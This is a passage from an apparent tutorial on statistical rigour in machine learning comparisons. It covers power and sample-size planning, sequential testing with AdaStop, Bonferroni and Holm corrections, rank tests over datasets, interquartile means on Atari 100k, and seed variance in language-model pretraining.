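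B's lead of 1.56 SDs is just above the threshold of 1.46, so it is probably an overestimate if most new methods bring small gains. Even if the true difference were 0.60 points, repeating the comparison with five new runs per method would give a significant result only about 58% of the time.

### What a nonsignificant result shows

A nonsignificant result from five runs rules out only very large differences. Even if the five-run means of A and B had been identical, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have extended 1.46 pooled SDs, or 0.56 points, to either side of zero. B could therefore still have been better by half a point, the smallest difference that matters in the example.

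To claim that two methods perform equally well for practical purposes, a researcher must show that the whole interval lies within a margin chosen in advance. Equivalence tests usually use the 90% interval, which extends at least 1.18 pooled SDs to either side with five runs per method. With five runs, a researcher therefore cannot establish equivalence within one pooled SD, however close the two means are.

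### Planning the number of runs

A researcher can estimate the number of runs in advance from the smallest difference worth detecting and the SD between runs. With many runs, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, SD · √(2/n). For 80% of experiments to pass this threshold, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, which makes 2.80 in total. If d is the standardized difference, then d = 2.80 · √(2/n), and solving for n gives

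n ≈ 15.7 / d² + 1.

The added 1 corrects for the SD being an estimate. The formula gives 64 runs for a difference of half an SD and 17 for one SD, as in the table.

Suppose the five runs of A and B are a pilot study, and half a point is the smallest difference that matters. Then d is 0.5/0.385 = 1.30, and the researcher needs 11 runs per method.

This number depends heavily on the SD, which is hard to estimate accurately from five runs. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas and colleagues work out what happens when a pilot study with five runs underestimates both SDs by 40%. To detect a difference of 0.9 true SDs, the researcher would plan 7 runs instead of 17, and would get slightly less than 50% power instead of the expected 80%. An underestimate this large in the pooled SD has a probability of about 6%, but smaller underestimates are frequent.

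Colas and colleagues advise at least 20 pilot runs per method and more final runs than the calculation prescribes. Twenty pilot runs take more compute than most entire comparisons, so a less demanding precaution is to plan with a deliberately high SD. With five runs per method, we can be 80% confident that the true SD is less than 1.32 times the pooled SD. In the example, multiplying by 1.32 raises the SD to 0.51 points and the planned number of runs to 18.

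Eighteen new runs per method add only 28% to the number of networks trained, because the researcher has already trained 65 per method, 60 of them for tuning. The new runs average out more of the variation between runs, but they don't reduce the effect of luck in the single round of tuning.

Colas and colleagues used this method to plan their comparison of the two DDPG variants described earlier. They had observed a difference of 1,382 points over five runs, and calculated that five runs had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size. Ten runs would lower this chance to 19%, so they used ten and detected the difference.

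The calculation's error rates of 51% and 19% apply to a one-sided test, but the p-value of 0.1 from the five runs is two-sided. With a two-sided test, five runs would miss the difference about 64% of the time, and 80% power would take 13 runs. The calculation also uses the difference seen in the pilot as its target. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −360 to 3,130 points, so the true difference is very uncertain, and a pilot that overestimated it by chance would lead to a plan with too few runs. The target should instead be a difference that would matter in practice.

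### Published gains compared with the noise

Published gains are often not much larger than the noise. Bouthillier and colleagues put the typical accepted improvement at about two SDs.

Five runs detect a difference of two SDs about three times out of four, but this is less reassuring than it first appears. That SD includes variation from the choice of data, which an ordinary table with five seeds omits. Accepted papers are also a selection of successful experiments, so the true improvements are probably smaller than the reported ones. And if the typical improvement is two SDs, many are smaller, and power falls quickly below two SDs.

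In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical imaging. Of these, 126 were about classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease, and 221 were about segmentation, marking the pixels that belong to an organ or a tumour. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers used a significance test.

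The best method typically beat the runner-up by only 0.01, both in accuracy and in the Dice score, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the marked area overlaps the correct one. The test sets were also small, with a median of 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

Christodoulou and colleagues calculated the probability of a false claim for the 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers with enough information. They define it as the probability, given the reported results, that the runner-up is actually at least as good as the winner. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

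### How the audit calculated these probabilities

The audit used a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior (a statement of which true values are plausible before seeing the data) and updates it with the results. The prior was flat, meaning that all possible combinations of correct and wrong answers were equally plausible.

In classification, images that both models get right or both get wrong do not show which model is better. Let p₁ be the probability that only the winner is right about an image, and p₂ the probability that only the runner-up is. The winner is truly better if p₁ is larger than p₂. A program draws many pairs of p₁ and p₂ from their posterior distribution, and the probability of a false claim is the share of pairs in which p₁ is not larger.

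For example, suppose two models classify 500 images with accuracies of 85% and 84%, and both classify the same 80% of the images correctly. Then only the first model is correct on 25 images, and only the second is correct on 20. This is weak evidence that the first model is better, and the probability of a false claim is 23%.

For segmentation, the probability comes from a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, as the chance of a value below

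√n · (μ_B − μ_A) / √( s_A² + s_B² − 2 · r · s_A · s_B ),

where n is the number of test images, μ_A and μ_B are the mean Dice scores of the winner and the runner-up, s_A and s_B are their SDs across images, and r is the correlation between their scores. This equals the p-value of a one-sided paired t-test, although the interpretation differs.

Papers hardly ever report how often two models are right about the same images, or how strongly their scores correlate. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore estimated both quantities from other experiments. For classification, they assumed that two models are both right on the same 67% of images, the median over 12 medical tasks with five network designs each. For segmentation, they assumed that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.67. They also estimated any SDs that papers omitted. They repeated the analysis with lower and higher values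 and judged the conclusions robust.

The assumption about classifiers probably makes the results look too bad. Two models with accuracies of 85% and 84% must both be right about at least 69% of the images, because together they get at most 31% wrong. When the assumed value was impossible for a paper, the audit replaced it with the nearest possible one, here 69%. This implies that the two models never make a mistake on the same image, which is implausible because some images are hard for every model. The example then gives a probability of 35% instead of 23%. The repeated analysis used a higher value, 83%, which avoids the problem in this example and gives a probability of 10%, but causes the same problem for models with accuracies of around 95%.

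Even 10% is above the audit's threshold, so a gain of one point on 500 images is still weak evidence. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that showing such a gain would take at least eight times as many test images for classification and ten times as many for segmentation. The exact figure of 86% is less certain. It also does not mean that 86% of the claims are false, since the audit counts every paper whose probability of a false claim exceeds 5%. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that many new methods bring no benefit, but weak evidence of a gain does not support that conclusion.

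The audit is too lenient in one respect. It accounts only for the uncertainty from the limited number of test images. Most of these papers make claims about methods, so the audit should also account for the variation between runs that retraining would add.

### Adding runs until the result is clear

An ordinary test gives more false positives if researchers train five runs, test, and add more runs when the result is not significant, as they might when they don't know the size of the difference in advance. Each test is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. Testing at the 5% level after every batch of runs gives about 8% false positives with two tests and 14% with five.

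A sequential test uses stricter thresholds to compensate for checking the results repeatedly. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) developed one for reinforcement learning, where few runs are common even though results vary widely from run to run. They found 18 papers at a 2022 conference that used a popular set of simulated robots. Eleven of these papers had three to five runs per method, and only three had more than ten.

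The researcher first chooses a batch size N and a maximum number of batches K. After each batch of N runs per method, AdaStop runs a permutation test on all the scores so far. It divides the permitted error rate of 5% equally among the K tests and excludes relabellings that would have stopped the experiment earlier. If the difference passes the threshold, training stops; otherwise the researcher trains the next batch. If the difference has not passed the threshold after K batches, AdaStop treats the methods as indistinguishable.

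With batches of five runs per method and at most five looks at the results, each look is allowed a 1% error rate. The ten scores can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, ignoring which group belongs to which method, so only the most extreme split is rare enough to meet that limit. AdaStop therefore stops after the first batch only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The scores of A and B overlap, so it would require five more runs of each.

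Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on the SAC and TD3 scores that Colas and colleagues had published. With up to five batches of four runs, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used 12 runs per method on average. They compare this with 15 runs for a test that fixes the number of runs in advance, but that figure comes from the table whose headings seem to be in the wrong order. If so, Welch's test needs between 15 and 20 runs, and AdaStop saves more than they report, but the Mann–Whitney test would need only about as many runs as AdaStop.

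The saving depends on being able to do many runs if necessary. With at most two batches of five, AdaStop detected the difference only 47% of the time, whereas Welch's test with ten runs detected it 64% of the time, again with corrected headings. The gain measured when a test stops early also tends to be too large, because lucky results make early stopping more likely.

AdaStop guarantees at most 5% false positives when the two methods have identical score distributions. If only the means are equal, the guarantee is approximate and requires many runs. In one simulation, a method that did well only in rare runs was compared with a steady method of the same mean, and the false positive rate reached 20%. Mathieu and colleagues recommend allowing for at least 30 runs per method in total, though clear differences need far fewer. In their comparison, five runs were enough to separate SAC from three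 other algorithms on one simulated robot. On another robot, the test could not separate SAC from PPO even after all 30 runs.

### Using new data splits instead of only new seeds

Five runs can also be more informative if each one uses a different split of the data. Eve and colleagues compared this repeated splitting, or cross-validation, with the usual practice of keeping one fixed split and changing the seed. On simulated data with 100 training examples, they trained each method 20 times with each approach. Using different splits reduced the SD of the average score by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

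For a small neural network, 45% of the noise came from which examples happened to be in the test set. New seeds cannot remove this noise, and 20 runs on the fixed split helped only about as much as doubling the test set. If a method has no randomness, repeating the run gives the same result, but new splits still help.

A researcher can check after three splits whether more are worthwhile. For each pair of splits, she takes the examples that were in both test sets and calculates how strongly the two models' errors on them correlate. Multiplying the average correlation by the share of data used for testing gives a number that Eve and colleagues call the redundancy, ω. K splits then reduce the noise about as much as a test set

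K / (1 + (K − 1) · ω)

times as large. With a 20% test set and a correlation of 0.5, ω is 0.1, so five splits are worth 3.6 times the test data and 20 splits 6.9 times. If the models always make the same errors, ω is 0.2 and the values are 2.8 and 4.2.

These figures describe how precisely one method's score is measured. Averaging over more splits can help less when comparing two methods, because testing them on the same examples already cancels some of the random variation in the difference between their scores. Still, averages over many splits rank methods correctly more often. In one comparison on restaurant and shop reviews, the language model XLM-RoBERTa usually scored higher than BERT on a single split, but occasional failed runs made its mean slightly lower. The ranking matched the correct order of the means in 24% of experiments with a single split and 56% with 20 splits.

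Proving that two models differ is harder than ranking them correctly. Cross-validation splits share examples, so an ordinary t-test on their scores would overstate the evidence for a difference. Eve and colleagues found that significance tests within one cross-validation detected real differences far less often than average scores ranked the models correctly, and that using more splits did not help.

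If more test data are available, using them can be simpler than adding runs. In Jordan's fully trained classifiers, nearly all the variation between runs came from luck with the test images. A test set four times as large halves this part of the SD. A difference of one SD then becomes almost two SDs, and the power of five runs rises from 27% to nearly 77%. This does not work for methods whose runs differ in real quality, such as the larger BERT model.

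## Comparisons over many datasets and many baselines

A typical results table in a paper compares several methods on several datasets, with a row for each method and a column for each dataset. Each cell gives a mean over about five runs, and the best score in each column is in bold. Every column has a bold score even if all the methods are equally good. With five equal methods and ten datasets, there is a 57% chance that at least one method will score best on four or more datasets by luck.

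### False positives in a large table

Suppose a researcher tests every difference in the table at the 5% level. If the m tests are independent and no methods truly differ, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) calculate 99.4% for a hundred tests in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*. They warn that simply counting the datasets with p-values below 0.05, a common practice in their field, is not valid.

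The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, m, so with ten tests each p-value has to be below 0.005. This works even when the tests are related, for example when several use the same five runs of a new method. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

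Suppose method B beats method A on four datasets, with these p-values:

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
| 0.041 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| 0.20 | 0.0125 | not reached |

One difference is significant after the Bonferroni correction, and two are after Holm's. The p-value of 0.041, from Welch's test in our running example, would have been significant if that had been the only comparison.

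Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's procedure for identifying the datasets on which a method is better, and they treat how many such datasets there are as a separate question. The results can support a higher count than the number of datasets Holm's procedure identifies. If B were better on at most two of the four datasets, the two largest p-values would rarely be as small as 0.041 and 0.20. Fisher's method, which combines p-values from independent datasets, gives a combined p-value of 0.048 for these two. The researcher can therefore claim that B is better on at least three datasets, although Holm's procedure lets her name only two.

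Corrections are expensive when each cell has only five runs. The table shows the effect of Bonferroni on Student's t-test.

| Tests | Threshold | Observed gap needed | Power for a true difference of 2 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.46 SDs | 79% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.42 SDs | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 2.74 SDs | 24% |

With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, A and B would have to be 0.93 points apart to differ significantly, instead of 0.56. Detecting a true difference of one SD with 80% power would take 29 runs per method instead of 17. Holm's procedure doesn't help with the smallest p-value, because it applies the same threshold there. With five runs per method, the Mann–Whitney test can't reach significance if there are seven or more tests, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.008 and 0.05/7 is 0.007.

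The researcher can limit this drawback by planning fewer tests. Comparing seven methods with each other takes 21 tests per dataset, but comparing one new method with six baselines takes only six. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions another option, controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences a paper reports. This is less strict, but readers must accept that some of the reported differences are probably false.

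### Why datasets are the sample

With these corrections, a researcher can say on which of her datasets B is better. But researchers usually want to claim that B is better in general, including on datasets nobody has tried yet. For such claims, Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, counts each dataset as one observation. Repeated runs make the score on each dataset more reliable, but they don't add observations.

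Suppose B's true advantage varies between datasets with an SD of τ, and scores vary between runs with an SD of σ. With M datasets and n runs per method on each, the variance of B's average advantage is

τ²/M + 2σ²/(nM).

More runs shrink only the second term. If τ is 1 point and σ is 0.4, five runs on each of ten datasets give a standard error of 0.33 points, and a hundred runs on each would only reduce it to 0.32. If we treated the 50 pairs of runs as independent observations in a t-test, we would get a standard error of only about 0.16. The t-test would then give a significant result about a third of the time even if the methods were equally good on average over all possible datasets.

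### Ranks over datasets

Demšar advises against averaging scores over unrelated datasets, because a one-point difference can mean much more on one dataset than on another, and one extreme result can dominate the average. To compare two methods, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The researcher computes the difference between the two methods' scores on each dataset, ranks these differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks separately for the datasets each method wins.

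In Demšar's example, a decision-tree program ran on 14 datasets, with and without tuning one hyperparameter. The ranks summed to 93 for the tuned version and 12 for the untuned one. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant if the smaller sum is at most 21, so tuning helped.

This test needs at least six datasets to reach significance, just as it needs at least six pairs of runs on a single dataset. The simpler sign test, which only counts wins, has the same minimum. Demšar's table for the two-sided sign test lists five wins out of five as significant at the 5% level, but the exact p-value is 0.0625.

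Some researchers count a win only if the difference on that dataset is significant. Demšar objects that this discards evidence. If one method beat another on all of a thousand datasets, nobody would attribute the result to chance, even if no single difference was significant.

For more than two methods, Demšar's procedure has three steps.

1. Rank the methods on each dataset, giving 1 to the best and average ranks to ties, and average each method's ranks over the datasets.
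2. Use the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. With k methods, N datasets and average ranks Rⱼ, the statistic is χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) · [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4].
3. If they do, use a further test to find out which methods differ. In the Nemenyi test, two methods differ if their average ranks are at least q · √(k(k + 1)/(6N)) apart, where q comes from a table and rises with k.

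Demšar applied this to four versions of the decision-tree program. The average ranks were 3.14 without tuning, 2.00 and 2.89 when one or the other of two hyperparameters was tuned, and 1.96 when both were. The Friedman test was significant, but the Nemenyi test found no significant difference between any pair, because the largest gap in average rank was 1.18 and the test required 1.25. Comparing the tuned versions only with the untuned one takes three tests instead of six. One tuned version was then significantly better with a Bonferroni correction, and two were with Holm's procedure. Since the choice of comparisons affected which differences were significant, there is good reason to make that choice before seeing the results.

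*MARS* (2026) describes the Nemenyi test as widely used but likely to miss real differences when there are few datasets. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) proposes more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs of classifiers.

Another weakness of average ranks is that the result for two methods can depend on a third. Suppose B beats A on eight of ten datasets. Their average ranks are 1.2 and 1.8, and the gap of 0.6 is just below the 0.62 needed for significance. If we add a method C that always scores between them, the gap doubles to 1.2 while the required gap rises only to 1.05, so B becomes significantly better than A. The Wilcoxon test avoids this because it uses only the scores of A and B.

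### How much the choice of datasets matters

Results can vary so much between datasets that the choice of datasets changes which algorithm comes first. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots and other simulated systems from recorded behaviour. They tuned the algorithms on 57 datasets, then drew thousands of random subsets of them. In 25% of the subsets with ten datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both measures. This fell to 15% with 20 datasets and about 10% with 25. By searching through the subsets, they found that any of three algorithms could come first, depending on which 10 to 12 datasets were used.

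These percentages probably understate the problem, because the subsets come from the same 57 datasets that determine the overall winner. The datasets are also not a random sample of possible tasks. When Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by the source of the recordings, such as humans or trained programs, rankings agreed less across these groups than across random groups of the same sizes.

### A hundred runs on 26 Atari games

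Reinforcement learning papers usually report a single number for a collection of tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues tested how reliable such numbers are. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits a program to two to three hours of practice on each of 26 video games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game.

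The researchers trained each of five published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games. They rescaled the scores so that 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to an average human. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs, such as five, from the 100. For each set, they calculated the usual summary by averaging the scores on each game and taking the median of those averages over the 26 games.

These medians varied so much that some published ones were far above or below the median expected from a new experiment. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although its published median was lower. The 95% intervals became acceptably narrow only with about 50 to 100 runs. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the algorithm SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% increase and 100 runs to detect a 10% increase.

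Medians from few runs were also biased, meaning wrong on average. Suppose the true averages on three games are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.35, and each run of the third game scores either 0 or 0.7. With a single run, the median is either 0.1 or 0.3, so it averages 0.2, while the true median is 0.3. For SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, which is more than a third of its lead over one competitor. The size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm, so it doesn't cancel in comparisons.

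### Scoring by the maximum

Some of the published scores were not comparable. The paper on the algorithm CURL reported the highest of ten evaluations during training, while the usual practice is to score the program at the end. Compared this way, CURL looked better than DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER scored far higher than CURL's published result. Their 100 runs also strongly favoured DER.

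The paper on another algorithm, SUNRISE, picked the best of eight hyperparameter configurations separately for each game, with three runs per configuration. Agarwal and colleagues did the same with DER, varying a hyperparameter that had no effect. This alone reproduced a large part of SUNRISE's reported advantage over DER. Picking the best configuration inflates the score for the same reason that picking the best seed does. If scores are normally distributed, the best of eight three-run averages is, on average, about 0.8 single-run SDs above the true mean.

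### Interquartile means, stratified bootstraps and performance profiles

Since few laboratories can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend three tools for getting more out of three to ten.

The interquartile mean (IQM) replaces the median. With ten runs on each of 26 games, the researcher sorts all 260 scores together, drops the lowest 65 and the highest 65, and averages the other 130. The IQM is a compromise between the mean, which a few games with enormous scores can dominate, and the median, which stays the same even if a program scores zero on almost half the games. For SPR, the expected value of the IQM differed by 0.006 between 3 and 100 runs, compared with 0.05 for the median, and detecting an improvement also took far fewer runs with the IQM.

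The stratified bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the IQM or any other summary. It works like the bootstrap for a single task, except that the researcher resamples the runs of each game separately, so that every game keeps the same weight, and then calculates the IQM of all the resampled scores together.

A performance profile gives more detail than a single number. For every score τ, it plots the share of all runs that scored above τ. If one algorithm's curve lies above another's everywhere, that algorithm is better at every level, but more often the curves cross. On a longer Atari benchmark, for example, the algorithm IQN had more runs above twice the human score than Rainbow did, but fewer runs above most lower levels.

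Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to re-examine other benchmarks. On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their inventors had claimed to beat.

### Why the bootstrap works better on many tasks

This advice is compatible with Colas and colleagues' warning against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs, because their warning concerns a single task, where the bootstrap makes the standard error too small and ignores the uncertainty in the SD.

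With many tasks, the uncertainty in the SD hardly matters. Five runs on one game give 4 degrees of freedom for estimating the spread, while five runs on each of 26 games give 104, provided that the games vary about equally. The standard error is still too small, no matter how many games there are. For the mean of normally distributed scores, a supposed 95% interval would contain the true value about this often:

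| Runs per task | One task | 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 5 | 85% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 94% |

Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern in real scores. Their intervals for scores pooled across games were too narrow with three runs and accurate with ten, while intervals for single games were often too narrow even with 30.

The pooled interval applies only to the 26 games in the benchmark. To estimate how an algorithm would do on other games, one has to resample the games as well, and doing so made the intervals much wider. This is consistent with Demšar's view that the datasets are the sample when the claim is general.

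D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, show that the choice of what to resample can greatly affect how often a confidence interval contains the true score. They study AI agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. Each app has many tasks, each task has many variations (with different stored data, for example), and the agent attempts each variation several times. In simulations based on real results, resampling only the attempts gave "95%" intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the variations as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling the tasks raised it to 95%. The attempts all come from the same trained model, so these intervals don't account for differences between training runs.

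### Recent use and criticism

The IQM is now a common headline score on Atari 100k. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), a new algorithm has a 34% higher IQM than an enlarged version of an older one and beats it on 19 of 26 games. The new algorithm beats the older one's standard version on 15. A sign test over the games gives a p-value of 0.03 against the enlarged version and 0.56 against the standard one, so the number of wins is only weak evidence that the new algorithm is better than the standard version.

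Some papers use the tools where they don't work well. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) computes intervals from 50,000 bootstrap samples but has only three runs per game. Extra bootstrap samples make the calculation more exact but add no information about the algorithm. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the IQM and the bootstrap to the seeds of a single task, without the pooling across tasks that makes the intervals reliable.

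Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object to the IQM itself. Scores on Atari 100k differ so much between games that the IQM removes entire games instead of unusual runs. The average score of four algorithms was 6.35 times the human level on Boxing and 0.014 times on Seaquest. Lim and colleagues split the 26 games into an easier and a harder half for such algorithms. On the harder half, the algorithm with the best overall mean did worst of those they compared, and its average was 21 times lower than on the easier half. The usual summaries did not show this, and in performance profiles the highest scores take up most of the graph.

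Lim and colleagues propose the harmonic mean of the two halves' averages a and b, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either average is low. Averages of 0.1 and 11 give 0.20, while 0.2 and 10 give 0.39, although the first pair has the higher ordinary mean. The objection is sound, but the new score depends on which four algorithms determine the split, and their own algorithm ranks first on it.

The IQM can also hide failed runs. In *SUN* (2026), one version of a new exploration method ranks second by IQM but fifth by median, because it fails with some seeds on the two hardest mazes and the IQM drops those runs. The paper counts this as an advantage because the IQM then describes typical performance, but the failures matter to someone who can train only once. A narrow interval around the IQM doesn't rule them out either. As Tanaka and Mahmood stress, the interval describes the uncertainty of the summary,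 not the spread between runs. *SUN* also reports the mean and SD for every task, and the failures are visible there, with an SD larger than the mean on one of the hardest mazes.

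## Comparisons when repeated training is too expensive

Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, takes so much computation that researchers often run it only once per method. For *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) needed 1,536 hours on Nvidia H100 processors to pretrain a model with 1.6 billion weights and 3,905 hours for one with 8 billion. Comparing two methods at the larger size with five runs each would have taken about 39,000 hours. They ran each experiment once and looked for a way to estimate the noise with less computation.

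### One run per method

In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three seeds for nearly all their main comparisons, on models with 360 million, 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion weights. They write that independent seeds are uncommon in pretraining comparisons at this scale, and cite two 2026 papers that compared models with 1 to 8 billion weights using a single run per method.

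They wanted to know whether a model learns better when training keeps the rows of its weight matrices at right angles to each other, within groups of a fixed number of rows. They scored each model by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. These are the losses of the smallest model after the shortest training:

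| Seed | No right angles | Groups of 8 rows | Groups of 32 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2.4616 | 2.4637 | 2.4660 |
| 1234 | 2.4631 | 2.4613 | 2.4679 |
| 5678 | 2.4617 | 2.4639 | 2.4681 |
| SD | 0.0009 | 0.0014 | 0.0012 |

Groups of 8 did better with seed 1234 and worse with the other two seeds, so the conclusion from a single run would have depended on the seed. The paired 95% interval for this difference runs from −0.0049 to 0.0065, so three seeds are too few to tell whether groups of 8 help or hurt. Groups of 32 did worse with every seed, by 0.0052 on average, with an interval from 0.0025 to 0.0078.

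Seed 42 was also the tuning seed, which breaks the rule of using new seeds for the final runs. This probably mattered little, because in two of the searches that Hu and colleagues list, the best learning rate beat the next best by 0.012 and 0.026, while the SD between runs was about 0.001.

### What repeated pretraining has shown

The largest public set of repeated runs is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It contains ten runs at each of five language model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Nine of the ten used new seeds, and the tenth already existed. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data. At each size, accuracies were similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs.

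Both exceptions were models with 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues found them by looking for accuracies more than two SDs from the average for their size. That criterion is weak on its own, because about five of 200 normally distributed scores would exceed it by chance. But these two runs were also the only ones whose loss suddenly jumped during training. If one run in five fails this way, a researcher who trains two methods once each has a 36% chance of at least one failure. The one-in-five rate is a rough estimate from two failures in ten runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

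*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) is less reassuring about models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale in academic research. The initial weights and the order of the data can shift their benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, so Allen-Zhu warns that gains of about 2% often come from chance. The two findings are compatible because a shift of two points is small next to the gap between a tiny model and one 30 times its size, but as large as many claimed improvements from a new network design.

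The loss varies much less. In the table above, its SD between runs was at most 0.0014, about 0.06% of the loss. When Hu and colleagues trained the same three methods nearly four times as long, the SDs were 0.0004 to 0.0007.

### Why the loss can be stable when benchmarks are not

The loss averages over millions of tokens and changes gradually with the model's probabilities. A benchmark may have only a thousand questions, and each answer counts as right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.26 and the best wrong answer 0.25. If another seed lowers the correct answer's probability to 0.24, the loss on that answer rises only from 1.35 to 1.43, but the model now gets the question wrong.

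The answers of small models often depend on the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models trained with different seeds gave the same answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the end of training, agreement was only about 0.5, even though the models had similar accuracies. If a benchmark had 1,000 questions, and the answers to 250 of them depended on the seed like independent coin tosses, Jordan's formula for unrelated errors would give an SD of 0.8 points in accuracy between runs. About 8% of pairs of equally good models would then differ in accuracy by two points or more.

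The loss is stable only on text that resembles the training data. Hu and colleagues trained on C4, a collection of web pages that excludes every page with a curly bracket, and therefore most code. On new pages from C4, the losses of the three unconstrained models lay within 0.0015 of each other. They differed by 0.007 to 0.009 on two other collections of mostly web text, and by 0.059 to 0.106 on code, mathematics and scientific papers. Three seeds were not enough to rank the methods on those last three kinds of text.

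A lower loss also does not guarantee better benchmark scores. Gao and colleagues put each document's web address before its text for most of training. Their model matched the average benchmark score (56.7) of a standard model trained on 50% more text, even though its perplexity, and therefore its loss, was higher (a perplexity of 13.3 against 12.9).

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise, calculating the loss on the benchmark's correct answers divided by their length in bytes. They tested it on models trained on 25 different text collections. For each pair of collections, they checked whether models with 150 million weights came out in the same order as models with 1 billion. On a set of mathematics problems, 51% of pairs were in the same order with the usual score and 90% with the loss. For the average of 30 benchmarks, the share rose from 77%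 to 84%. Their formula uses the same kind of score at both sizes, so these figures do not show that the small models' loss predicts the large models' accuracy.

### Repeating only the baseline

A researcher who can't repeat everything may repeat the baseline and train the new method once. The new score then has to lie outside the range in which another baseline run would probably fall. With n baseline runs, the lead over their mean must exceed

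t · SD · √(1 + 1/n),

where t is the usual multiplier with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Baseline runs | Lead needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 SDs |
| 3 | 5.0 SDs |
| 5 | 3.0 SDs |
| 10 | 2.4 SDs |

A single run of method B would need to score above 85.6 to be significantly higher than method A's five runs. None of B's five runs did, although their mean was significantly higher than A's in Welch's test.

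This calculation assumes that the new method varies as much as the baseline, and one run of the new method is not enough to check this. A new method can be less stable. Hu and colleagues tried a variant with groups of 1,024 rows, and one of its three runs diverged. The same problem arises when researchers apply one noise estimate to a series of experiments. Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one configuration of one model and used the spread of its results to judge other models and training recipes, which they acknowledge is an assumption.

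### Measuring the spread on a smaller model

Repeating training takes less compute with smaller models, but their results can vary more or less between runs than those of the model of interest. Hu and colleagues trained three methods on a second text mixture. The pooled SD of the loss was 0.0013 for models with 360 million weights and 0.0003 for models with 1.3 billion. Using the smaller models' SD for the larger ones would have hidden real differences. In *PolyPythias*, by contrast, both unstable runs occurred at the largest size, so repeating only the smaller models would not have revealed the instability.

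### Repeating only the end of training

Gao and colleagues trained their standard model through 90% of its training, then ran the last 10% three times, each time with different text. The average scores over ten benchmarks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, with an SD of 0.1. On single benchmarks the SD was as high as 0.9. They concluded that the average is a stable measure. Their new method's gain of 1.0 point is about ten times the SD of the average.

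The three runs share their initial weights and 90% of their training, so this SD is probably too small. The learning rate had also fallen to about 12% of its peak before the runs separated, which limited how far they could diverge. Summers and Dinneen found that networks sharing only the first tenth of training ended up nearly as different as networks sharing nothing, but that result does not extend to networks sharing the first nine tenths. The three runs show how much the final stretch of text matters, and their SD is a lower limit for the full variation rather than an estimate of it.

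### Using the checkpoints of a single run

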